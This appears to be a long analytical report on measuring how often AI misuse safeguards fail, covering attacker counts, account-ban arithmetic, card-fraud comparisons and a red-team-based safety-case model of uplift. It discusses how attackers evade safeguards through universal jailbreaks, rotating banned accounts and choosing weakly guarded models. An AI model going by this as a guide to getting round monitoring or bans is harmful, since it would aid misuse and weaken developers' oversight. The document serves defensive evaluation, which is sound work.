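There can be many attackers even when none are detected. None of the cyberattack cases in Anthropic's September report involved Fable. If Anthropic has an independent 50% chance of detecting each such attacker, then by the same 95% standard as the rule of three, there could have been up to four. If the chance is 5%, there could have been up to 58. Attackers may also have used other models instead. Zhipu tried to copy Fable's cyber abilities, gave up, and moved to Claude Opus 4.6 and another US company's model because Zhipu's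 employees thought those models had weaker safeguards.

Using a single d for all attackers can also mislead, because those who try most often are easier to detect. Suppose that every attempt has a 1% chance of exposing the attacker, and that 1,000 casual attackers make 10 attempts each while 100 persistent ones make 500 each. The company will detect about 96 of the casual attackers and 99 of the persistent ones. The detected attackers will have made an average of 260 attempts each, compared with 55 for all 1,100 attackers. Even if the company calculated N correctly from the overall d, using 260 as k would overestimate the total number of attempts nearly fivefold.

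Skill can distort the count in the other direction. Suppose 190 of the 200 detected attackers are amateurs (d = 50%) and 10 are professionals (d = 5%). The true numbers are then 380 amateurs and 200 professionals, so professionals are 5% of detected attackers but about a third of all attackers.

Some operations are hard to detect even when they send many messages. Anthropic found a network of fake dating apps that had used Claude to send about 2.36 million messages in two weeks. No single exchange revealed the fraud, so checking exchanges one at a time would have missed it.

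### How to estimate d

A developer could estimate d by having red-teamers open ordinary accounts and behave like real attackers, without the monitoring staff knowing which accounts were theirs. If monitoring caught 20 out of 100, the estimate of d would be 20%, with a 95% range of about 13% to 29%. With 200 real attackers detected, N would then be between about 700 and 1,500. If monitoring caught none of the 100, the rule of three would put d below 3% and N above 6,600. The accuracy of the estimate depends on how closely the red-teamers imitate real attackers, and they may find it hard to imitate a state-sponsored group with thousands of accounts.

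A second approach uses the overlap between two independent ways of detecting attackers. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake like this, by marking one catch and seeing how many marked fish turn up in the next. If one method detects n₁ attackers, the other detects n₂, and m appear on both lists, then

N ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m

Suppose that automated monitoring detects 150 attackers and user reports identify 80, with 30 on both lists. The company has detected 200 different attackers, and the formula gives N = 400, so d is 50%. If the lists had 120 and 83 names with three in common, the company would still have detected 200, but N would be about 3,300. The second estimate is very sensitive to the size of the overlap, because with two names in common instead of three it would be about 5,000.

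Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes both kinds of detection, automated systems and reports from users, but the two are unlikely to be independent. If careless attackers are easy to find by either method, the overlap will be too large and the estimate of N too low. If the company bans attackers as soon as its monitoring flags them, users can't report them later, which makes the overlap too small and the estimate too high. User reports also help little when someone privately asks a chatbot about poisons, since nobody else sees the conversation.

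Two AI companies could estimate how many attackers they both missed by comparing lists of the attackers each has found. OpenAI noted in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) that attackers may use different models at different stages of their work, so some should appear on both lists. The companies would have to compare what each had found on its own, before exchanging tips. Anthropic already shares information about attackers with other developers, and overlaps that come from tips can't be used in the estimate.

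Later discoveries give a third estimate. When the police, a security company or a newer classifier uncovers an old operation, the developer can check whether it had already caught the people involved. If it had caught 8 of 40, d would be about 20% for operations of that kind. In July 2026, for example, Microsoft reported a method of stealing data through hotel wifi that a Russian espionage group in Anthropic's September report had also used. A collection of such cases would be more useful than one, but it would still leave out operations that nobody discovers. Card companies can more easily measure what they missed, because customers complain about charges they didn't make.

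Campaigns also take time to discover. In *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September 2026, OpenAI dated the earliest activity it had observed to the first week of July. A count made in August might have missed this campaign, so estimates of N for recent months will tend to be too low.

### Starting from the number of users

Another way to estimate N is to multiply the number of users by the share who are malicious. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) gives a total of 1.2 billion weekly users. With 50 attempts per attacker and p = 0.001, the estimates are:

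| Malicious share of users | N | Expected failures per year |
|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 1,200 | 60 |
| One in 100,000 | 12,000 | 600 |

Both shares sound tiny, and few people would have a strong intuition about which is closer to the truth, but the choice changes the estimate as much as a tenfold error in p would. These values of N may also be too low even if the share is right, because more people use the product over a year than in a single week.

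Directly measuring the share of users who are attackers would be difficult. To show that it is below one in a million, a company would have to examine about 3 million randomly chosen users and find no attackers. An automated check would take less work, but if it flagged one innocent user in 1,000, it would flag 1.2 million innocent people while finding at most 1,200 attackers.

Ban counts also leave the number of attackers uncertain. 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), a Chinese news report, reports that OpenAI bans thousands or even tens of thousands of accounts a week for coordinated copying of its models. A week with 12,000 such bans would mean about one banned account for every 100,000 weekly users. But as Anthropic's cases show, a handful of organisations could be running all the banned accounts.

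### What bans do to the number of attempts

Bans protect a model mainly by reducing k. Suppose an attacker is willing to make 50 attempts, each with p = 0.001, and stops after the first success. Without bans, the chance of success is 1 − 0.999^50, or 4.9%. Now suppose that each failed attempt also carries a chance b = 10% of a permanent ban. To make another attempt, the attacker must both fail and avoid a ban, which has probability r = (1 − p) × (1 − b), or about 0.9. Adding up the chances of succeeding on the first attempt, the second and so on gives

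P(success within K attempts) = p × (1 − r^K) / (1 − r)

For K = 50 this is about 1%. The average number of attempts falls from 49 to 10, and the chance of success falls by the same factor of five.

But the attacker may open a new account after each ban. He can then make all 50 attempts, which returns his chance of success to 4.9%, and he loses about five accounts on average. If 1,000 attackers do this, the developer will issue about 4,900 bans, compared with about 985 if every ban had been permanent. A rising ban total can therefore mean that banned attackers are returning.

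Attackers with many accounts needn't stop at 50 attempts. If they use each account until they are banned or have made 50 attempts, the chance of at least one success is:

| Accounts available | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 5 | 5% |
| 20 | 18% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 273 | 93% |

Zhipu used 273 accounts in ten days, and Anthropic found one reseller of access to Claude running more than 20,000 at once. The price of an account matters most for attackers like these. A success takes about 100 accounts on average, so it costs $100 if an account costs $1 and $5,000 if an account costs $50. Identity checks can raise that price. Anthropic can require them when an account shows signs of abuse, such as reselling access, and bans accounts that fail.

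Companies also try to ban whole networks at once, so that an attacker loses the replacement accounts too, but this doesn't always work. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba had been using, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. To allow for such recoveries, we can multiply b by the share of bans that stop the attacker permanently. If that share is one in five, b falls from 10% to 2%, and the chance of success within 50 attempts is 3.1%, still well below the 4.9% without bans.

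The calculation so far covers only the search for a first success. An attacker who already has a reliable jailbreak rarely fails, so bans for failed attempts rarely affect him. If p is 90% and each failure still carries a 10% chance of a ban, an account lasts for about 100 attempts and yields about 90 prohibited answers. To stop him sooner, the developer has to detect successful attempts, which is one reason to test bans separately from the safeguards that block requests.

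## What card fraud practice teaches about rates, thresholds and adaptation

Cardholders report fraud that banks miss, so the payments industry has been able to measure its failure rate for years. It has not expected that rate to reach zero.

### Three ways to state the same failures

The European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank collect fraud figures from payment firms in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). According to their *2025 Report on Payment Fraud*, people made about 111 billion payments in 2024 with cards issued in the area, and 17.06 million of these, worth €1.29 billion, were fraudulent.

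| Card payments, 2024 | Fraud as a share of payments | Fraud as a share of value |
|---|---|---|
| In person | 0.003% | 0.007% |
| Remote (mostly online) | 0.068% | 0.091% |
| All | 0.015% | 0.033% |

The overall fraud rate by value is about twice the rate by number because the average fraudulent payment was €76, while the average payment was €36. An online shop that predicted its own fraud from the overall rate by number would expect less than a quarter of the fraud rate for remote payments.

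Trends can also depend on the measure. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), from the trade association of British banks, has ten years of figures for UK cards. (It gives the ratio of fraud to turnover without a unit, but a percentage fits the losses.)

| UK card fraud | 2016 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards defrauded | 1.82 million | 3.78 million | +107% |
| Losses | £618 million | £595 million | −4% |
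| Losses as a share of turnover | 0.084% | 0.057% | −32% |

The number of card fraud cases doubled, total losses barely changed, and losses as a share of card spending fell by a third. These measures differ because the average loss per case fell from about £340 to £158 and spending on cards grew. A yearly count of AI safeguard failures could mislead in the same way if the typical failure became less serious or if use of the model grew quickly.

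These rates can't be compared with an attack success rate, because they divide by all payments, most of which are legitimate. UK Finance also reports that banks stopped £1.33 billion of attempted card fraud in 2025. Adding the £595 million that succeeded gives £1.93 billion of attempts. By value, the safeguards therefore failed on 31% of attempted fraud but only 0.057% of turnover, a more than 500-fold difference. If an AI developer reports that 0.05% of all conversations contain a safeguard failure, the safeguards could still be letting through a third of the attacks.

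### Fraud that comes to light late

A fraudulent card payment can look legitimate for weeks, until the cardholder sees it on a statement and disputes it. The bank may then reverse the payment, which is called a chargeback. Chargebacks are an imperfect measure of fraud, since customers also dispute payments for goods that never arrived, but they reveal fraud that a firm's detector missed.

The EBA requires firms to count late-reported fraud in the quarter when the payment took place and to recheck that quarter's rate. Suppose a firm handles €1 billion of remote card payments in a quarter and knows of €500,000 of fraud when the quarter ends, a rate of 0.05%. If customers report another €200,000 over the next two months, the rate for that quarter rises to 0.07%, which can put the firm over a legal limit it seemed to have met.

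Firms report fraud losses for the period in which they book them, which can be later than the period of the payment. In the EEA, the value of card fraud rose by 4% in 2024, but reported card losses rose by 29%, to €1.33 billion. That is slightly more than the value of the year's card fraud, so some of the losses probably came from earlier payments. Losses also grew faster than fraud across all kinds of payment, and the EBA and ECB suggest this means firms recovered less stolen money. Delays in booking losses could also explain part of the faster growth.

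UK Finance says victims may take years to realise that an investment or a romance was a scam. Many of the cases recorded in 2025 therefore probably began earlier, and even in payments the figures for a recent year are provisional.

### A permitted rate that falls as the amount rises

EU law generally requires strong customer authentication for electronic payments, meaning that payers must prove their identity in at least two ways, for example with a password and a code sent to their phone. A payment firm can skip this step for a remote payment that it judges low-risk, but only if its fraud rate is low enough. The text on EUR-Lex, the EU's database of legislation, sets these limits for cards:

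| Largest payment that can skip authentication | Highest permitted fraud rate | Expected fraud on a payment of that size, at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| €100 | 0.13% | €0.13 |
| €250 | 0.06% | €0.15 |
| €500 | 0.01% | €0.05 |

The last column is the amount multiplied by the rate. Between €100 and €250, the permitted rate falls roughly in proportion to the increase in the amount, so the expected fraud per payment stays about the same. The rule is much stricter at €500, where the payment is five times as large as at €100 but the permitted rate is one-thirteenth as high. A firm whose fraud rate equalled the EEA average for remote card payments, 0.091%, could skip authentication only for payments up to €100.

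A firm calculates its fraud rate by value over 90 days and must include all fraud, even if it recovered the money. It must tell the regulator immediately if the rate exceeds a limit. If that happens for two quarters in a row, the firm must stop using the exemption for that range of amounts until its rate has been back within the limit for a full quarter. Exceeding the limit therefore leads directly to stronger safeguards. Firms are also liable for unauthorised payments they exempt, which gives them a reason to be careful even when they are well below the limit.

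The rule pools authenticated payments with those that skip authentication, so, as with any pooled target, a low rate in one group can offset a high rate in another. Suppose a firm authenticates €90 million of payments, with a fraud rate of 0.04%, and exempts €10 million, with a rate of 0.2%. Its overall rate is 0.056%, within the limit for payments up to €250, even though the rate on exempted payments is more than three times that limit. An AI developer with one target for all requests could meet it while its safeguards on one dangerous subject remained weak.

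Firms seem to choose low-risk payments fairly well. Card payments exempted as low-risk had a fraud rate of 0.08–0.09% in 2024, about the same as remote card payments in general. The EBA and ECB point out that most exempted remote payments have more fraud than the overall card rate of 0.033%, but that rate includes much safer in-person payments.

These limits will probably change. A&L Goodbody's *PSD3 and PSR*, a law firm's guide to the EU's new payment rules, says that new technical standards will replace the current ones and adjust the exemptions. The Council of the EU adopted the new Payment Services Regulation on 29 October 2026, but Parliament still had to vote, as Berryman noted in *Two EU sites, two clocks* (2026). Another law firm, Clifford Chance (2026), says most of the regulation will apply 21 months after it enters into force, which now means August 2028 at the earliest.

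### Why most alerts can be wrong

When fraud is rare, even an accurate detector raises mostly false alarms. Suppose one payment in 10,000 is fraudulent, and a detector catches 99% of fraud and wrongly flags 0.1% of legitimate payments. Out of a million payments, 100 are fraudulent and the detector flags 99 of them. It also flags about 1,000 of the 999,900 legitimate ones. Only 99 of its 1,099 alerts are right, or about 9%. In general,

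share of alerts that are right = (c × b) / (c × b + f × (1 − b))

where b is the base rate (the share of payments that are fraudulent), c is the share of fraud that the detector catches, and f is the share of legitimate payments it wrongly flags. Catching the last 1% of fraud would hardly change the result. To be right half the time, the detector would need to cut its false positives by a factor of ten, to about one legitimate payment in 10,000.

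A larger share of the same detector's alerts would be correct where fraud is more common. At the EEA's fraud rate for remote card payments, about 40% of its alerts would be correct, compared with 3% for payments in person. Both shares would be somewhat higher if the detector also screened the attempts that other safeguards now stop. In the earlier example of one attacker per million AI users, about one alert in 1,000 would be correct.

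A second check can make alerts much more reliable, because fraud is no longer rare among the flagged payments, where it makes up 9%. If another detector had the same accuracy and made independent mistakes, it would flag 98 of the 99 frauds and only one of the 1,000 legitimate payments, so 99% of its alerts would be right. Having a classifier that uses little compute pass suspicious requests to a stronger one, as Anthropic did in one version of its safeguards, has the same appeal. But two models with similar training will often make the same mistakes, and then the second adds much less. Payment firms have an advantage because they can ask the customer to authenticate, which provides new information and takes an honest customer only a little time.

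### Choosing a threshold

Fraud detectors usually give each payment a score, and the firm decides how high the score must be before it blocks the payment. A lower threshold catches more fraud and blocks more honest customers. To compare the two, the firm needs to put a price on each mistake. Let L be the loss from a fraudulent payment and C the cost of blocking a legitimate one, including lost sales and annoyed customers. If the score is a reliable probability q that the payment is fraudulent, blocking is cheaper when q × L is greater than (1 − q) × C, which means

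block if q > C / (C + L)

The average case of remote purchase fraud in the UK cost £132 in 2025. If a wrongly blocked payment costs £5, the firm should block any payment with more than a 3.6% chance of being fraudulent, even if the payment is probably honest.

Here is how the choice might look for a million payments, 100 of them fraudulent, with invented detection figures:

| Setting | Frauds caught | Honest payments blocked | Total cost if a fraud costs £132 | Total cost if a fraud costs £1,320 |
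|---|---|---|---|---|
| No detector | 0 | 0 | £13,200 | £132,000 |
| Loose | 70 | 100 | £4,460 | £40,100 |
| Medium | 90 | 400 | £3,320 | £15,200 |
| Strict | 99 | 1,000 | £5,132 | £6,320 |

The medium setting is cheapest for ordinary fraud, but the strict setting is cheapest when each fraud costs ten times as much. Moving from medium to strict catches nine more frauds but blocks 600 more honest payments, so it is worthwhile only if a fraud costs more than about £333. The EU applies the same logic when it sets lower permitted fraud rates for larger payments.

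The calculation also depends on who bears the losses. In the EEA, the firms reporting card fraud bore only about a third of the losses in 2024, while their customers bore 38%. A firm that counts only a third of the £132 loss would block a payment only once the chance of fraud reached 10%. CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, adds that fraud also creates disputes that have to be resolved and weakens confidence in digital payments. The gap between a firm's own losses and society's is probably much wider for AI developers, who would bear very little of the harm from a serious attack with their model. A developer that set its threshold by its own losses alone would block too little.

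### How fraudsters adapted

Criminals could use a hidden reader to copy the magnetic stripe on older cards and make a working duplicate. Chips made this much harder, and UK Finance credits them with the fall in counterfeit fraud since 2008. But a chip doesn't stop someone from using stolen card details to buy things online.

| Type of UK card fraud | Losses, 2016 | Losses, 2025 | Cases, 2016 | Cases, 2025 |
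|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfeit cards | £36.9 million | £4.7 million | 109,000 | 18,000 |
| Remote purchases | £432.3 million | £423.5 million | 1.44 million | 3.20 million |

Remote purchases already accounted for 70% of card losses in 2016, so much of the shift probably happened earlier. Cases have more than doubled since then, partly because online shopping has grown, but losses have fallen slightly. The figures therefore don't show that every pound saved on counterfeits was lost online instead. Still, fraudsters now concentrate on remote payments, which in the EEA in 2024 made up only 18% of card payments but about 83% of card fraud.

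Fraud also moved abroad. Criminals typically use counterfeit UK cards in countries that haven't fully adopted chips. For cards issued in the EEA, the fraud rate was 17 times higher on payments to recipients outside the area, where authentication may not be compulsory, than on domestic payments. This is much like attackers choosing the AI model with the weakest safeguards.

Strong authentication made fraud harder online too. Within the EEA, card payments without it had about twice the fraud rate of those with it. This comparison can't isolate the effect of authentication, because firms choose which payments to exempt. Authenticated bank transfers even have a higher fraud rate than unauthenticated ones, probably because firms authenticate the riskier transfers.

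Criminals responded by deceiving the customer. UK Finance describes fraudsters who trick people into revealing one-time passcodes, then use the codes to make a purchase or add the victim's card to a digital wallet. The EBA (2025) reported that new types of fraud often target exempted payments or manipulate people into authenticating fraudulent ones. Among EEA bank transfers, the share of fraud by value that involved manipulating the payer rose from 65% in 2023 to 74% in 2024. For cards, the share was only 9% in late 2024, up from 6% in early 2022, which suggests that stealing card details still works well enough for criminals.

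The UK totals show what a narrow measure can miss:

| UK payment fraud | 2020 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised (a criminal makes the payment) | £784 million | £703 million | −10% |
| Authorised (the victim is tricked into paying) | £421 million | £576 million | +37% |
| Total | £1,205 million | £1,280 million | +6% |

Someone who measured only unauthorised fraud would report a 10% improvement. We can't tell how much of the increase in scams came from criminals who gave up on unauthorised fraud, since scams might have grown anyway.

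The same pattern appears among scams. Banks can now check whether the name on an account matches the intended recipient, which helps catch criminals who divert a payment meant for someone else. These diversion scams fell from over half of authorised fraud losses in 2020 to under a quarter in 2025. The check is little use when victims believe in a fake investment and intend to pay the person selling it. Losses from investment, romance and similar scams rose by 35% in 2025.

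A yearly estimate for AI safeguards therefore needs separate values of N, k and p for each route attackers can take, and a guess about how many attackers will switch routes.

### Where the comparison fails

Card fraud is frequent enough for a firm to measure its rate quickly. A firm with a million remote card payments a quarter would expect about 680 frauds at the EEA rate, with a standard deviation of about 26 if the frauds were independent. It would probably notice a 10% increase within a quarter or two. By contrast, a developer whose safeguards allowed an average of three severe failures a year would have a 5% chance of a year with none, and may have replaced the model before it had enough years of data to compare.

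Fraud losses are also measured in money, so a bank can put £132 into the threshold formula. There is no agreed figure for the harm of helping someone towards a chemical attack that may never happen. If the expected harm were £10 million per failure and a wrongly blocked request still cost £5, the formula would mean blocking any request with more than a one-in-two-million chance of leading to such a failure. By the rule of three, a developer would have to check about six million requests from a group and find none harmful to show that the group was below that level. Developers therefore have to rely much more on judgment than banks do, as Anthropic did when it chose to block many probably harmless requests to Fable 5.

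A bank can return stolen money. UK Finance says banks refund almost all victims of card fraud, although the EEA figures show that customers elsewhere often bear the loss. A developer can't take back dangerous instructions or undo an attack with a refund, so a policy of tolerating some failures and compensating for them afterwards is harder to justify.

For measurement, the biggest difference from card fraud is that nobody complains when a model gives someone instructions for a weapon. The failure may never be discovered if no attack follows, and even if one does, investigators may never learn that a model helped.

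Less severe AI misuse can be much closer to card fraud. The fake dating apps that used Claude, for example, had many potential victims who could later complain to a bank. But those victims would not know which model had written to them. To use their complaints as card companies use chargebacks, banks and AI developers would have to match reports of scams with the models' records.

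## A safety case that converts evasion effort into yearly risk

If nobody complains about a failure, a developer has to infer the harm from something it can measure. In May 2025, Clymer and colleagues proposed measuring how long an attacker must spend getting past the safeguards. The hypothetical developer in their proposal then estimates how many attackers would still succeed if that time were added to their projects. The method uses this added time in place of the bypass probability p, and it estimates completed harm per year instead of the number of prohibited answers.

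The estimate supports a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough to use in a given setting. The developer argues that its model could add serious risk only by helping novices along one known route to harm. It also argues that its tests put an upper limit on that risk a month ahead, and that it will act within a month if the limit approaches a set threshold. The argument defines a novice as someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000, so it doesn't cover skilled groups like the state-sponsored hackers who used Claude Code. A developer worried about such groups would need a separate argument.

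I​n what follows, a "project" is what Clymer and colleagues call a misuse attempt, a novice's effort of more than two weeks.

### Measuring how long evasion takes

Experts on the threat first write a set of harmful requests that represent the steps along the route. Red-teamers try to get them answered, and a grader scores each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the unguarded model's answer). For each red-teamer, the developer then plots a safeguard evasion cost curve, which shows the number of requests fulfilled against the time spent evading safeguards.

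The rules favour the red-teamers. They can start with the easiest requests and submit an answer every five minutes, with no penalty for wrong ones. A real novice needs answers in a useful order and could lose weeks by following a wrong one. Red-teamers can also use whatever a novice could, including jailbreaks bought on the black market. The developer pays its contractors a bonus for doing well and drops those who do much worse than the rest. None of them should own shares in the company, because shareholders gain if the test goes well and the release goes ahead. If these rules work, the test will underestimate evasion time, which is safer than overestimating it.

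Each curve ends where the red-teamer stopped, so the developer has to extrapolate to requests that nobody has fulfilled yet. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026) uses a method from medicine on a similar problem. It tries a series of attack strategies on each harmful goal, records which one first succeeds, and plots the share of goals still unbroken after each strategy. Goals that never break count as surviving to the end of the test, which leaves open whether they would have broken later. The curve distinguishes a model that breaks early from one that breaks late, even if both end with the same attack success rate. But it measures effort in strategies rather than hours, so a developer would have to measure how many hours each strategy takes before using it here.

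The developer tests account bans separately, because banning red-teamers during the main test would leave them less time to look for jailbreaks and make the results more erratic. In the main test, red-teamers keep their accounts but learn when they would have been banned, and the developer adds time to their score for each ban. A second red team measures how much time to add by trying to get new accounts past the identity checks. Experts then adjust the figure for illegal methods that the team can't use. For example, if a red-teamer spends 40 hours on evasion and would have been banned three times, and a new account takes 10 hours to get, the score is 70 hours. This method treats a ban as a delay, whereas the earlier ban arithmetic treated it as a chance of being stopped for good.

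The hypothetical developer's daily patching creates a different problem. A novice with a universal jailbreak might need only three answers that day because the rest of the project takes up his time, but a red-teamer has no other work and could get the whole set of requests answered before the next update. During red-teaming, the developer therefore updates the safeguards after 24 hours or three fulfilled requests, whichever comes first.

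The adjustment can change the result greatly. Suppose there are 60 requests, each universal jailbreak takes seven hours to find, and each answer then takes five minutes. Without the adjustment, the red-teamer finishes in 12 hours. If an update after every three answers forces a new search, he needs 20 jailbreaks and 145 hours. The adjustment is fair only if the updates in the test are based on jailbreaks that the developer would also have noticed in real use. Real attackers don't submit their answers for grading as red-teamers do, so their jailbreaks may be harder to notice.

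If red-teamers rarely find jailbreaks, the developer will learn little about patching from the main test. Clymer and colleagues suggest making several variations of each jailbreak they find and giving them to different red-teamers. The developer can then see how patching would have worked in many cases instead of one.

### The uplift model

The developer puts the evasion times into a model with these inputs:

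| Symbol | Meaning | Source |
|---|---|---|
| a | Expected number of projects a year | Experts |
| D | Expected damage per successful project | Experts |
| T | Time a novice is willing to invest, with probability density f_T(t) | Experts |
| p_none(t) | Chance of success after time t without the AI | Experts |
| p_pre(t) | The same with an unguarded model | Experts, using capability tests |
| Q | Requests a novice makes per unit of time with an unguarded model | Experts, using capability tests |
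| E(r) | Total time spent evading safeguards to get r requests answered | Red-team test |

The first equation defines uplift as the risk with the guarded model minus the risk without the AI:

uplift = R(post) − R(none)

The next two calculate those risks:

R(none) = a × D × ∫ p_none(t) f_T(t) dt

R(post) = a × D × ∫ p_post(t) f_T(t) dt

The integral is the average chance of success across everyone who tries, from people who give up after a few weeks to people who continue for years. Multiplying it by a gives the expected number of successes a year, and multiplying that number by D gives the expected yearly damage.

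A text version of the paper has p_pre in the equation for R(none), but the definitions imply it should be p_none. With p_pre, the first equation would subtract the risk of an unguarded model from that of a guarded one, so uplift could never be positive and every developer would pass.

The fourth equation gives the success curve for the guarded model:

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

A novice using an unguarded model completes r requests in time r/Q. With safeguards, the same requests take r/Q + E(r), so he needs E(r) longer to reach the same chance of success. Safeguards therefore stretch the curve along the time axis.

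In an invented example, there are 20 projects a year, half lasting 3 months and half lasting 12. The safeguards double the time needed, so a project achieves as much in 12 months with the guarded model as in 6 months with the unguarded one.

| Situation | Success in 3 months | Success in 12 months | Expected successes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.5% | 2% | 0.25 |
| Unguarded model | 1% | 6% | 0.70 |
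| Guarded model | 0.5% | 2.5% | 0.30 |

The unguarded model adds 0.45 successes a year and the guarded one adds 0.05, so the safeguards remove about 90% of the uplift. If a success caused 100 deaths on average, the uplift would fall from 45 expected deaths a year to 5. A developer with a threshold of 10 could release the guarded model but not the unguarded one.

In this model, a universal jailbreak is dangerous mainly if it keeps working. Experts at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) needed more than seven hours to find one for the harder of the two models that Davies compared. If a novice had to spend seven hours once, at the start of a three-month project, the delay would hardly matter and the uplift would return to about 0.45. If daily patching forced another seven-hour search for each eight-hour day of work, the project would take nearly twice as long.

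AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) adds that a novice would probably need far longer than its experts to develop a similar attack. But novices can copy jailbreaks. The institute had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested, and basic, widely available jailbreaks worked on some of them. On those systems, a novice may need little more time than it takes to find a working jailbreak online.

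### How uncertain the result is

Uplift is the difference between two uncertain numbers, so a small error in either can change it greatly. If the chance of success in 12 months without AI were 1.5% instead of 2%, the uplift in the example would double to 0.10. If it were 2.5%, the uplift would be zero. Few experts could confidently choose between these three percentages.

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should measure harmful uplift in studies with people, comparing AI with conventional tools. AISI has done this for one step, writing laboratory protocols for recovering a virus. Non-experts who used leading models had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible protocol, compared with those who used only the internet (95% range 2.8 to 7.9). If 10% of the internet group had succeeded, this would mean about 34% of the AI group did.

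Measuring the chance that a whole project succeeds would be much harder. A trial with an 80% chance of detecting the difference between success rates of 0.5% and 1% would need about 4,700 people in each group, each working for three months on something harmless but equally difficult. For the most serious harms, developers will therefore have to combine measurements of single steps with expert judgment.

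Clymer and colleagues call their model "a toy model with highly uncertain parameters", although they think an uncertain model is generally more helpful than none. They recommend caution wherever a safety case depends on the model's details. Pessimistic inputs can protect against underestimating risk, but Clymer and colleagues warn that too much pessimism would be "crying wolf" and would burden developers unnecessarily.

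E(r) is a random variable because some people find a jailbreak much sooner than others, and using only its average can cause another error. Suppose half the novices in the example lose no time and half need three times as long. The average project still takes twice as long, but if we draw straight lines between the known points of the success curve, the expected number of successes is 0.44 instead of 0.30, and the uplift is 0.19, almost four times as high. The developer should calculate a success curve for each group and average the results.

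The fourth equation can also give safeguards too much credit. If they tripled the time for everyone, the expected number of successes would be 0.18, fewer than the 0.25 without any AI. This assumes that novices would keep using a model that refuses to help them. Some might, but those who noticed they were wasting their time would go back to books and search engines, so a cautious safety case should never let uplift fall below zero.

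### What the model holds fixed

Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind the model and say that some are false but that a developer can make all of them conservative. This is difficult for the number of projects, *a*. The model uses the same *a* with and without AI, but people may start a project because AI makes it look feasible. RAND's *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* models a related effect, in which falling costs steadily enlarge the set of actors with a reason to acquire a dangerous AI capability.

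The calculation needs one value of a for the number of projects with AI and another for the number without it. If the guarded model raised the number of projects in the example from 20 to 30, the expected successes would rise to 0.45 and the uplift would quadruple to 0.20. A developer might set a to 30 in both situations to be conservative, but this would also raise the risk without AI, and the uplift would be only 0.075.

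The assumption that projects are independent distorts the estimate less, because dependence doesn't change the expected number of successes. But if the novices relied on a shared jailbreak, an average of 0.30 successes a year might mean six in one year out of twenty and none in the others, and six at once could overwhelm hospitals or emergency services.

Projects may not be evenly spread over the year either. An attacker who follows the reasoning in *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)* might save a jailbreak for a stronger model, and others might start their projects on the day a jailbreak becomes public. The simulation below assumes neither happens.

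The strongest assumption is that AI affects risk only through the time a project takes. AI might also help a novice do more damage. If successes with the guarded model were 20% more damaging, the uplift would equal 0.11 ordinary successes instead of 0.05.

Besides slowing people down, safeguards such as identity checks and reports to the police may deter some people from trying at all, which would lower a. The model leaves out this benefit, so the assumption is conservative in this respect.

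A novice can also spend money to save time. His budget of up to $30,000 is about twice the $14,200 that Timm and colleagues gave as a lower bound on the cost of finding a universal jailbreak for the two models they couldn't break. The hypothetical developer plans for this by buying jailbreaks on the black market whenever their price falls to what a novice might pay. Automation can save time too. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. An attacker might then spend only a few minutes of his own time on an attack that takes hours of computing.

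Carmakers use a broader measure of effort. *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (2026) describes an industry standard that scores attacks on time, expertise and other obstacles, with higher scores for harder attacks. An attack scores 4 points for time if it takes up to a month and 17 if it takes up to six months. Needing an expert adds 6 points, and needing several adds 8. On these two factors, a week's work by an expert scores 7 (1 for time and 6 for expertise), compared with 17 for six months' work by a layman.

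The broader measure doesn't solve the problem of shared knowledge. Changes in what attackers know can move the score for time and expertise by up to 16 points, while the bands that separate high, medium and low ratings are only 5 to 14 points wide. A published attack method can therefore change the rating of hardware that hasn't changed. Similarly, a jailbreak posted online shifts the evasion effort curve of an AI system whose safeguards are the same as before.

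### A universal jailbreak and a one-month deadline

Because jailbreaks spread, Clymer and colleagues want the red-team test to continue while the model is in use. Red-teamers spend months looking for jailbreaks and search the internet and black markets, as an attacker might. The developer keeps updating E(r) and the estimated risk. If the estimate is on course to exceed the threshold, the developer has one month to improve the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restrict access to the model. AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* also recommends regular reassessment.

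To see whether a month is soon enough, Clymer and colleagues simulated the worst case. Novices start projects at random times, and then a universal jailbreak makes the safeguards useless. From then on, each novice continues from where he is, but as fast as he would with an unguarded model. In the invented example, a novice six months into a project has got as far as he would have in three months without safeguards, and has a 1% chance of success. After three more months with the jailbreak, his chance is 2.5%, compared with about 1.75% if the safeguards had stayed intact.

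The yearly risk therefore rises gradually. In the published simulation, the risk took three months to cross the threshold, so a developer that acted within one month would have stayed below it. The three-month figure comes from example inputs, and Clymer and colleagues call their choice of one month arbitrary. If a developer's estimated risk started just below the threshold, it would cross much sooner.

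The month begins only when the developer learns of the jailbreak. With a three-month delay, the developer has two months to notice it and one to respond. Fixes can be quick. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, OpenAI fixed two flaws that US government testers had found in ChatGPT Agent in one business day. Those flaws let outsiders hijack a user's session, however, and were not misuse jailbreaks.

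Companies may take longer to notice a jailbreak. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, but researchers lack a safe and reliable way to tell them. A secret jailbreak could easily keep working beyond the two months. If its half-life were six months, as the earlier rough estimate from 0DIN's figures suggested, it would still have about a 79% chance of working after two months.

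Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* describes a real system for detecting universal jailbreaks quickly, using a bug bounty, classifiers that review conversations afterwards, and partnerships for sharing threat intelligence. Anthropic also gives some users access to models whose output its real-time classifiers don't restrict, so a full test of evasion time would have to include stealing or fraudulently obtaining one of those accounts.

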